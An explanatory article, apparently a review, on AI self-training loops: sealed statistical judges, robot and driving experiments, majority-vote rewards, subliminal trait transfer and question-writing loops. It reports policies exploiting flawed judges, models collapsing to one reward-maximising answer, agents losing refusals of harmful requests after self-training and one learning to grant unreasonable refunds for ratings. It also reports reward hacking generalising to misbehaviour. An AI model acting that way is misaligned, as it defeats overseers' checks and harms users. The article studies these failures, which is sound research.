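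The statistical test compares the two policies one condition at a time. If d_i is the new policy's score minus the old policy's score under condition i, the test must decide whether the average difference is above zero. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every trial would give chance many opportunities to produce a false gain. SealedLoop instead treats each possible average m as a bet. In simplified form, a bettor who starts with 1 has, after n trials,

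K_n(m) = Π_{i=1}^{n} ( 1 + λ_i (d_i − m) ),

where the stake λ_i depends only on earlier trials and is small enough to keep K positive. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that K ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore rules out any m for which K reaches 20. It accepts the new policy once it has ruled out zero and every negative average, and rejects it once it has ruled out zero and every positive one. If the trials run out first, the old policy stays.

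The chance of keeping a worse policy is therefore at most 5% per decision, however often the test checks. This guarantee holds only if the test conditions are independent of the new policy. If the training process had access to them, it could fit the policy to those conditions alone.

### How a robot's judge came to accept failures

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put a grocery item in a basket. In each round, the policy made 300 attempts, and a classifier judged each one by its final camera images. The policy then trained on the attempts that the classifier accepted, and the classifier retrained on its own labels.

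In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of the new policy's 196 failures, although the object never reached the goal region in any of them. In the two examples Huang and colleagues show, the gripper still holds a can at the near edge of the basket, and the final image differs from a success by a few pixels. The original classifier, saved before the loop began, also gave both examples high scores, so the policy had found a weakness that was there from the start.

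In another run, retraining weakened the classifier in a different way. One round's new training data contained no failures, and the retrained classifier then accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures. The original classifier accepted none of them.

These errors did less damage than the worst rounds suggest. In the 45 rounds it judged, the classifier kept one policy that the sealed test rejected and discarded three improvements that the sealed test confirmed. From familiar starting positions, success rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the classifier in charge and 18 with the sealed judge. From new starting positions, it rose by 2 and 6 points respectively. The sealed judge prevented wrong decisions but did not clearly produce better policies on these tasks.

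A stronger judge did not reliably fix the problem. Five ready-made models accepted between 3% and 69% of the 196 failures, compared with 33% for the classifier. The large model accepted only 3%, but it also rejected 31% of true successes.

### Driving gains that did not transfer

The driving experiment used NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recorded traffic and scores planned paths from 0 to 1. The loop used scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, while the sealed judge used scenes from Boston. For each training scene, the policy proposed 20 paths, a learned critic picked the one it judged best, and the policy trained on that path.

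In runs that started from a published driving model, the score rose by 0.047–0.058 on the loop's own evaluation scenes but fell by 0.075–0.107 in Boston. Both figures use the true score, so judge error cannot explain the difference. A perfect judge scoring only the loop's scenes would have kept 8 of the 15 new policies, all of which did worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop also appeared on unfamiliar drives through the training cities, so the move to a new city explains only part of it.

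Judge error also appeared in other runs, which started from a model trained on less data. When the critic was retrained on its own preferences, its reported gain in the first round exceeded the sealed gain by 0.095, with 0.070 due to judge error and 0.025 to the transfer gap. In all three runs, this critic kept a policy that was worse in Boston.

When the sealed judge decided, it kept none of the 15 new policies. A test that rejected everything would have done the same, so Huang and colleagues also tried the sealed judge on 76 pairs of policies whose difference they had measured on the whole pool. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses.

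They then built a loop that could improve, by having the policy imitate human drivers on new scenes. The policy's score in Boston rose from 0.638 to 0.649 when decisions were based on the critic, to 0.674 with the sealed test, and to 0.689, the best result, with the true score on the loop's own scenes. The gains in this loop transferred, but the sealed test left many small later improvements undecided, so guarding strictly against false gains can mean missing some real ones.

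### The real-vehicle test

Huang and colleagues also used two versions of a published driving model to drive a full-size electric van. One had learned by imitation, and the other had received further reinforcement learning, which raised its simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904. Neither had trained on data from this van. A safety driver, who did not know which version was in control, intervened when necessary.

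On the main route, which was 144 metres long with a left curve, the reinforced version went further than the imitation version in all six pairs of drives. It averaged 51.6 metres before the safety driver stepped in, compared with 41.2 metres. If the two versions were equally good, the reinforced one would win all six pairs about 1.6% of the time.

The result supports the direction of the simulator gain, but none of the 12 drives got past the first half of the curve, because both versions steered towards the inner curb. SealedLoop's test, which estimates the size of the gain, was still inconclusive after six pairs. Both versions completed every drive on a straight route, and the team drove only one pair on a right-hand curve. The experiment tested only one training step, so it does not show how a loop would behave over several rounds on a real vehicle.

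### When training on successes lowers performance

In a separate control experiment before starting the robot loop, Huang and colleagues further trained one policy on different kinds of data. Training on the policy's own successful attempts lowered its success rate by 27 percentage points in the larger of two tests. Training on the original demonstrations raised it by 31 points, and training on an equal mixture of the two raised it by 6, which was within the margin of error.

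Demonstrations that went through the same storage and training software as the agent's attempts still raised success by 25 points, so the software did not cause the drop. The policy may have learned little from its own successes. In 93% of cases, six attempts from the same starting position all succeeded or all failed, so most successes probably came from positions that the policy already handled. That would explain a lack of progress better than a drop in success, and the team did not establish the cause.

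The control covers one policy on one task, so it does not show that self-generated successes always do harm. In the loop itself, the sealed test confirmed 12 gains among 45 policies that had trained only on their own accepted attempts. A sealed judge can only discard bad updates, so the loop still needs training data that sometimes produces good ones.

SealedLoop also needs a trustworthy outside measure of success. The robot experiments used the simulator's exact record of whether the object had reached the basket, but a physical robot has no such record. When the team tried a vision-language model instead, it recognised 82% of successes but also accepted 24% of failures as successes.

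### Revising the judge as the policy changes

Developers can also update the judge with information from outside the loop. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* that a fixed judge becomes a bottleneck because an improving policy makes new kinds of mistakes. When their system detects a plateau, or a growing mismatch between the judge's rewards and a separate evaluation based on human-written answers, it asks people about selected cases and revises the judge's scoring rubric where their assessments differ from the judge's.

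The team tested this on models that explain and plan driving decisions. Each new policy started from the same weights and had the same training budget, so differences came from the revised judge and the data it selected. In the separate evaluation, the starting model's explanations scored 60.6, compared with 67.3 for the policy trained with the first judge and 71.6 for the policy trained with the third. The driving changed much less, with the average error of the planned paths at 2.14 metres at the start, 2.18 with the first judge and 2.12 with the third.

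### Majority votes as rewards

Some loops have no outside judge. In test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, the model answers each question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way on the AIME 2024 competition problems, without the solutions. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

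This success seems to conflict with the warning about weak policies. At the start, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied widely, so most differed from the most common answer and correctly earned a reward of 0, even when the most common answer was wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

High overall accuracy, such as the 92%, does not show that the rewarded answers are reliable, because it counts correct rejections as well as correct acceptances. If a policy succeeds on 5% of attempts, a judge that rejected everything would be correct about 95% of the time. When the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too.

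Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation for the gains. The majority's mistakes were mostly specific to individual questions, so they cancelled out across a batch. All questions share the same network, and in a typical batch, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. On 76 questions with a wrong majority answer, the combined update still made correct answers more likely in 82% of cases. However, training with true answers gave better final results. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where a model has the same misconception about many questions, or where training repeats the same questions until their errors add up.

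The benefit also depends on what the model already knows. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found large gains from TTRL only where the model already suited the task. Zuo and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest level of a mathematics test and 17 on the hardest.

### How a vote locks in a wrong answer

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority vote. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less likely one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. With five votes, the majority is wrong about 32% of the time, and with 65 votes, about 5%. If the model instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, adding votes makes a wrong label more likely.

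Training then strengthens whichever answer gets ahead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analysed this race for multiple-choice questions. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable logit and two answers lead the rest, the chance that the second-placed answer wins is approximately

Φᶜ( ζ / (σ√η) ).

Here ζ is the initial difference between the two logits, η is the step size, σ measures the accumulated noise in the votes, and Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The second answer wins about 31% of the time if ζ is half of σ√η, and about 2% of the time if ζ is twice σ√η. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right.

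In a real network, answers share weights, so updating one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others. Hwang and colleagues included this effect and could forecast, before training, which answer the model was likely to settle on for each question. In the runs they continued for 300 updates, one answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and the model didn't later switch to another answer on any of them.

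### Collapse to the same answer

Longer training can make the model produce answers that ignore the questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on separate tests first rose about as fast as it did when rewards were based on the true answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the model's reward suddenly increased. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

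If the model always answers "1", every vote is unanimous and every attempt earns the full reward. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to agree with itself likewise settled on the same letter for most of 64 multiple-choice questions.

Rewarding a model for being confident in its own output is no safer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared this reward, called self-certainty, with majority voting. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Majority voting helped only models that already specialised in mathematics, and a general 3-billion-parameter model improved temporarily on science questions before collapsing after 500 updates.

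Shafayat and colleagues found that training remained stable when they collected the starting model's majority answers once and used them as fixed labels. Accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes. The fixed labels still contained mistakes, but the policy could no longer earn more reward by changing them to match its behaviour. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Developers can also stop training at peak performance, which the team located using true answers for 1% of the problems.

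### What exact checkers still miss

Program tests and proof checkers avoid this circularity because their results don't depend on whether the policy agrees with itself. Huang and colleagues note that the loops that have run reliably without people are those with this kind of judge. These judges can still accept the wrong thing.

A test suite checks only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes ten randomly chosen tests about 90% of the time, and 1,000 tests almost never. But if the suite is fixed and omits a case, a program that fails only on that case will always pass. Repeated training can then favour that fault, just as the robot's classifier favoured cans at the edge of the basket. False rejections can happen too, as when server crashes in AppWorld counted as the agent's failures.

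A proof checker verifies every step, so unless the checker itself is faulty, it accepts no invalid proofs, even from a very weak policy. But it does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so an agent that mistranslates the problem can produce a valid proof of an easier statement.

Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with exact answer checks. A Llama model came close to its highest reward after 55 updates but gained only 10.8 points on a separate test. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 updates and gained 29.7 points. A language model that examined the solutions found that many of Llama's correct answers did not follow from its reasoning, which suggests that Llama had memorised the answers. The answer checker gave these solutions full marks, as it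 would any solution with a correct answer, whatever other habits it showed.

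## Habits that pass from one model generation to the next

Filtering on success tends not to remove habits that do not affect success, and it spreads them if the judge favours them even slightly. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts contain a certain phrase, and the judge accepts those attempts 10% more often than the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.1, so about 10% of attempts contain it after 25 rounds, even if every accepted answer is correct.

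### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI described a habit of this kind in its own models in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

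The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and most of them came from responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then looked for a cause in its reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited data sets.

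This explained the habit under the Nerdy prompt, but the words also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although the reward applied only with it. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% with the prompt and one from 0.01% to 0.02% without it are both a doubling.

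A search of the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5 turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused.

OpenAI inferred a feedback loop from these findings. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words. The words become more common in the model's attempts, developers use some of those attempts as fine-tuning data, and the next model uses the words even more. The company measured how often the words appeared, the reward's preference for them, the parallel rise and their presence in the fine-tuning data. It did not report how much the recycled data contributed, which would require comparing models trained with and without that data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4, as would be expected from the loop. However, its training began before OpenAI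 had found the cause, so the reward may have directly increased its use of the words.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the words. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to use them.

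### Repetition in successful coding attempts

A habit that doesn't prevent success can still make the next model worse at its task. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained coding models on attempts that a student model began and a stronger expert model finished. They kept only attempts that passed every unit test, and trained only on the expert's part. Some of these successful attempts contained long loops, usually with the agent repeatedly reading files in chunks, but the problems were easy enough for it to succeed anyway.

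The team removed any attempt that repeated the same action three times in a row or called a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. This removed 8.5% of the attempts in the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student and 3.6% in the one with a 32-billion-parameter student. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The two students were tested on different versions of SWE-bench, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

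| Student | Before training | Trained with the filter | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 13.3 | 17 | 11 |
| 32 billion | 31.2 | 40 | 36.4 |

Without the filter, the smaller model ended up worse than before training. A few bad attempts can cause this because imitation trains the model on every action. If an agent reads files 60 times and takes five other steps, its attempt adds 60 examples of reading files to the training data and five of everything else.

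The larger model still improved without the filter, by 5.2 points instead of 8.8. GPT-5 classified that model's failures and found no more loops than in the model trained on filtered data, so something other than looping may explain the smaller gain.

This was a single round with an expert's help, not a self-training loop. Lauffer and colleagues also trained the students on their own unaided successes, with the repetition filter in place. The smaller model gained little or nothing, and the larger one became much worse, so passing the tests and avoiding obvious loops was not enough to make an attempt good training data. A policy for a simulated robot arm had also got worse after training on its own successes.

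### Traits in data that never mention them

Developers can write a rule against loops because loops are visible in the data, but other traits pass from one model to another through data that show no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated their main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

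1. A prompt tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards everything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

A control student trains on number lists that the same model generated without the animal prompt. If the two students differ consistently, training on numbers alone cannot explain the difference.

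The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, though not for every animal. Students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. The teachers' lists showed almost no trace of the preference. A simple classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell them from the control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

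Checking for correct answers doesn't prevent the transfer either. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had teacher models with a favourite animal write solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded every solution that reached a wrong answer or mentioned the animal, which left data much like the data in a training loop that imitates its own successes. Training on the remaining solutions raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points on average across five models. The rise was 13.3 points for Gemma and less than one point for two of the others. Training on solutions from teachers without a favourite left the average almost unchanged.

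### Why a shared starting model matters

The effect depends mainly on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Let θ₀ be those weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on any data differ from the starting model's by about Md, where the matrix M records how much each output changes with each weight. A student that learns to match these outputs by minimising the squared error first moves by

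Δθ = η MᵀM d,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · Δθ = η ‖Md‖² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, d, whatever the data are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, d points in the direction that lowered the teacher's loss, so the student's step cannot raise that loss. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar guarantee by following the student's predictions instead of its weights. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its matrix also differs, and its first step can point toward or away from d.

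The theorem covers only one small step, so *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measures what happens over many steps. Its networks classify handwritten digits and have three extra outputs that play no part in the classification. The teacher learned to classify digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In 78% of the steps, the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed only that part of the updates, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

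Self-training usually satisfies the condition, because each version starts from the base model or from its predecessor. A version that continues from its predecessor's weights starts with all the predecessor's traits. For a version that restarts from the base model, d contains everything that earlier rounds changed, and imitating the stored attempts moves the new version back towards those changes. Restarting may therefore fail to remove an unwanted trait, even if the trait never appears in the stored attempts.

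Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a prompt about loving owls has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activity, and that much of what the student learns is a similar vector. When the vector was removed from the teacher, its data transmitted almost nothing. One model's vector did not reliably help to predict the other model's number lists, which would explain why transfer between different models usually fails.

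### How long a trait lasts, and when it grows

Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned the first teacher until it mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Each generation after that was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on lists of numbers its predecessor had written. Across three chains, the first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the base model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. They chose two of the chains because unusually many of their teachers' lists passed the number filter, so a typical chain may transmit less of the preference.

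Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in the test, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers on every question. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that the model still carries.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Most experiments with language models use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), transfer is strongest when this addition has an intermediate size and disappears when training changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank training such as LoRA. A self-training loop that updates every weight may therefore be much less likely to pass on traits this way, although the digit classifiers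 transmitted traits under full training too. The system prompt also mattered in one experiment by Nief and colleagues. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt matched the one from training and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

None of this makes a trait stronger than it was in the teacher. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested whether repeated training can strengthen one in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave models visible traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and trained each version on text from the previous one. When they started each version from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. In the rare cases where a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent.

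Traits grew reliably when each version continued from the last one's weights and learned to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. Such training rewards whatever distinguishes the two models, so every cycle further reinforces a trait picked up early. The growth mostly disappeared when Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the original model. The Nerdy reward similarly reinforced the habit in OpenAI's models, which may explain why it grew instead of fading.

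A judge model can pass a preference to the model it scores, even if nobody intends it to. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train student models that wrote invented words or numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and its score was the probability it gave to the student's text. In 17 of 46 experiments, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred another animal. The student learned only from its own outputs and their scores. Removing the part of the reward on which the two judges differed stopped the transfer.

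The shifts were small. In one example, the relative likelihood of two animal names changed by 7%, and in several experiments the students' actual choices hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. Their reward also doesn't resemble a grade for completing a task, so the size of the effect in an ordinary training loop is unknown. It would matter most where the agent and judge share a base model.

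### Losing safe behaviour without unsafe data

Self-training can also remove habits that developers want to keep. A model that practises coding tasks gets no reward for refusing harmful requests, so nothing in the loop maintains its refusals. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for harmful side effects of an agent's self-improvement. They tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. After self-training, all the models responded safely to harmful requests less often, and in runs of 200 steps the decline was gradual. The training data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. In a separate test, an agent that operates a computer avoided phishing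 sites before self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

These tests compare models before and after self-training. Fine-tuning on other data can also weaken refusals, so the decline may be ordinary forgetting rather than an effect specific to self-generated data.

An agent's stored experience can have a similar effect when its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of software repair and gave it the summaries in its prompt. The agent then refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%. In a simulated customer-service job, the agent changed abruptly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as the way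 to earn good ratings.

In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's work on coding tasks. The winning design generated three answers and combined them, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can pass on part of that change through harmless conversations. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two models by altering their internal activity, then trained students on their answers to harmless questions. The most weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 4% for the unaltered teacher and 6% for that teacher's student. The increase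 in the student's compliance was therefore (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%, of the increase in the teacher's. With Llama 2, the student complied with only 5% of harmful requests when its teacher complied with 45%, but with 25% when its teacher complied with 94%. Vo and colleagues point out that nobody filtered these answers for signs of weakened refusals, so the visible wording may have passed on some of the effect.

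Learning to exploit a flaw in the judge, known as reward hacking, may also make a model misbehave outside the task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking had generalised to broader misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a weaker effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. On the main measure, 0% of the model's answers were misaligned, the same as for a comparison model trained without the hacks. But an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active, which the paper treats as a possible early warning.

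### What a data filter can remove

Filters work best against habits that developers can describe, such as using creature words or repeating commands. Someone has to notice the habit first, and OpenAI noticed too late for GPT-5.5. A crude rule can also discard good data. For example, most uses of "frog" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data were legitimate.

Filtering by meaning is much less effective against subliminal traits. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) tested students trained on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

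Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success by restricting the training instead of the data. They minimise

L = L_imitation + λ(t) · KL(π₀‖π),

where π₀ is the base model. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. On the mathematics solutions, this reduced the average rise in naming the animal from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the average gain in mathematics accuracy was 22.2 points instead of 23.0. The cost was higher for Llama 3, which gained 7.3 points less in accuracy. A penalty late in training worked less well than an early one.

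In the digit experiment, the same method reduced the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because the student started learning the trait again as the penalty faded. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that another method, STIFLE, identifies and prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

If a model stops refusing harmful requests because its training data no longer include refusals, filtering the data won't help, because there are no bad examples to remove. Developers have to add refusals to the data, or test each new version for safety and discard those that fail.

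## Whether loops keep improving over many rounds

Inherited habits and errors do not necessarily stop an agent from getting better at its task. Over many rounds, a loop can follow four courses:

- Steady gain: the success rate keeps rising, on new tasks as well as familiar ones.
- Plateau: further rounds change the success rate no more than chance would.
- Reversal: the headline score rises while the variety of the agent's attempts, or its performance on new tasks, falls.
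- Collapse: the headline score itself falls far below its peak.

Developers cannot tell a steady gain from a reversal with only one score per round. They also need pass@k at a large k, which falls when the agent loses rare solutions, and a test on tasks unlike those in training. Telling a gain from a plateau takes many test tasks and several training runs. If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, its success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 3-point rise in the next round could easily be chance. Developers who report only their best version can miss a collapse that came after it. Scores can also rise, level off and then collapse, so whether a loop seems to keep improving depends partly on when developers stop it.

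### The generation-verification gap

Without an outside judge, a model can still select among its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain this way. Let w(x, y) be the weight that the judge gives to answer y to question x, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Selection turns the policy π into

π_w(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · w(x, y).

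If J is the average share of correct answers, the generation-verification gap is

gap = J(π_w) − J(π).

The gap is how much more often the accepted answers are right than the model's answers in general. If training reproduces the accepted answers to within an error ε in J, the next version improves by the gap, plus or minus ε.

For a single question, suppose the model is right with probability p and accepts a fraction t of its right answers and f of its wrong ones. Subtracting p from the formula for a judge's precision gives

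gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / ( pt + (1 − p)f ).

Suppose the model gets half of its answers right (p = 50%), and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers (t = 90%) and 30% of the wrong ones (f = 30%). Then 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 25 points over the model's own accuracy. The model can therefore improve with a mediocre judge, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

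The formula also shows why the gap closes. As training removes the errors that the model can recognise, the remaining errors are ones it judges correct, so t − f shrinks. The gap is also zero on any question where p has reached 0 or 1, so even a perfect judge cannot help a model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong.

Song and colleagues tracked the generation-verification gap in four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on school mathematics. Each model answered the problems, judged its own answers and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions.

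Measuring accuracy alone would have overstated the value of selection. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had improved by more than the gap, because training had also taught them the required answer format.

The initial gap depends on the task and the model. On trivia questions it was below one point, even for a model that answered 41% correctly, probably because recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap, although checking a sudoku is simple in principle. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. This is another reason a fixed judge becomes a bottleneck.

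### Reversal behind a rising score

Replacing the model's judgment with known answers removes the judging error, but the model's answers can still become less varied. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, two sets of mathematics problems and programming. The first round used supplied solutions. In every later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each problem, and the next model trained on those answers alone. One version of the loop trained models to imitate the correct answers, another used direct preference optimisation on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third alternated between the two.

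The success rate generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. For example, Llama 2 went from 41.6% to 53.9% on school mathematics in five rounds of imitation. When Wu and colleagues examined one of the models, Mistral-7B, more closely, they found that its correct and incorrect answers had both become less varied in wording, meaning and equations. They call this pattern of rising scores and declining variety "self-improvement reversal".

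They also collected the problems that a later version solved and the first-round version did not. With up to 64 attempts, the first-round version solved nearly all of them. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more likely, as later work on pass@k also found. However, a problem counted as unsolved if the first-round version's single most likely answer was wrong, even if many of its other answers were right, so the selection method partly explains the result.

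When Mistral trained on school mathematics and took a test of harder algebra, imitation and the alternating method lowered its accuracy. Preference optimisation raised it, but widened the relative difference between the easiest and hardest levels:

disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model got better at simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The growing disparity alone does not show this. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on level 1 and from 10% to 12% on level 5, the disparity grows from 0.75 to 0.80 even though accuracy improved on both levels.

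### Loops that write their own questions

A model eventually learns little more from a fixed set of questions, so some loops also generate new ones. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one base model. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one many times and learns from the majority answer. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had gained an average of 3.8 points on general tests. But as the questions got harder, the majority answers were correct less often.

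The loop collapsed over five rounds. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) attributes this partly to the quality of the questions. GPT-5.6-Sol, a large outside model, checked 200 questions from each round and classified a growing share as invalid, meaning not well posed. *R-Zero*'s filter made the problem of invalid questions worse. It keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the Solver's answers agree, in order to drop those that are too easy or too hard.

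A hypothetical pool of 80 valid and 20 invalid questions shows how that can happen. If the Solver's answers to half the valid questions are almost unanimous, the filter drops those 40. Invalid questions tend to produce disagreement, so perhaps 15 of the 20 stay. The invalid share then rises from 20% to 27%.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The researchers concluded that invalid questions contribute to the Solver's decline. However, the repairs may also have added some outside knowledge, since a stronger model wrote them.

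Label accuracy can fall without the judge getting worse. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third trained model, a Judge, and labels pairs of answers by how the loop produced them. Over the rounds, fewer of these labels matched an outside model's judgments. The paper attributes this to harder tasks, where the two answers are closer in quality. But one type of label became more reliable. It assumed that an answer built up from subtasks was better than a direct one. This matched the outside model's judgment in only 21% of first-round pairs, but more often once the Solver had improved. A labelling rule that fails for a weak policy can therefore work for a stronger one.

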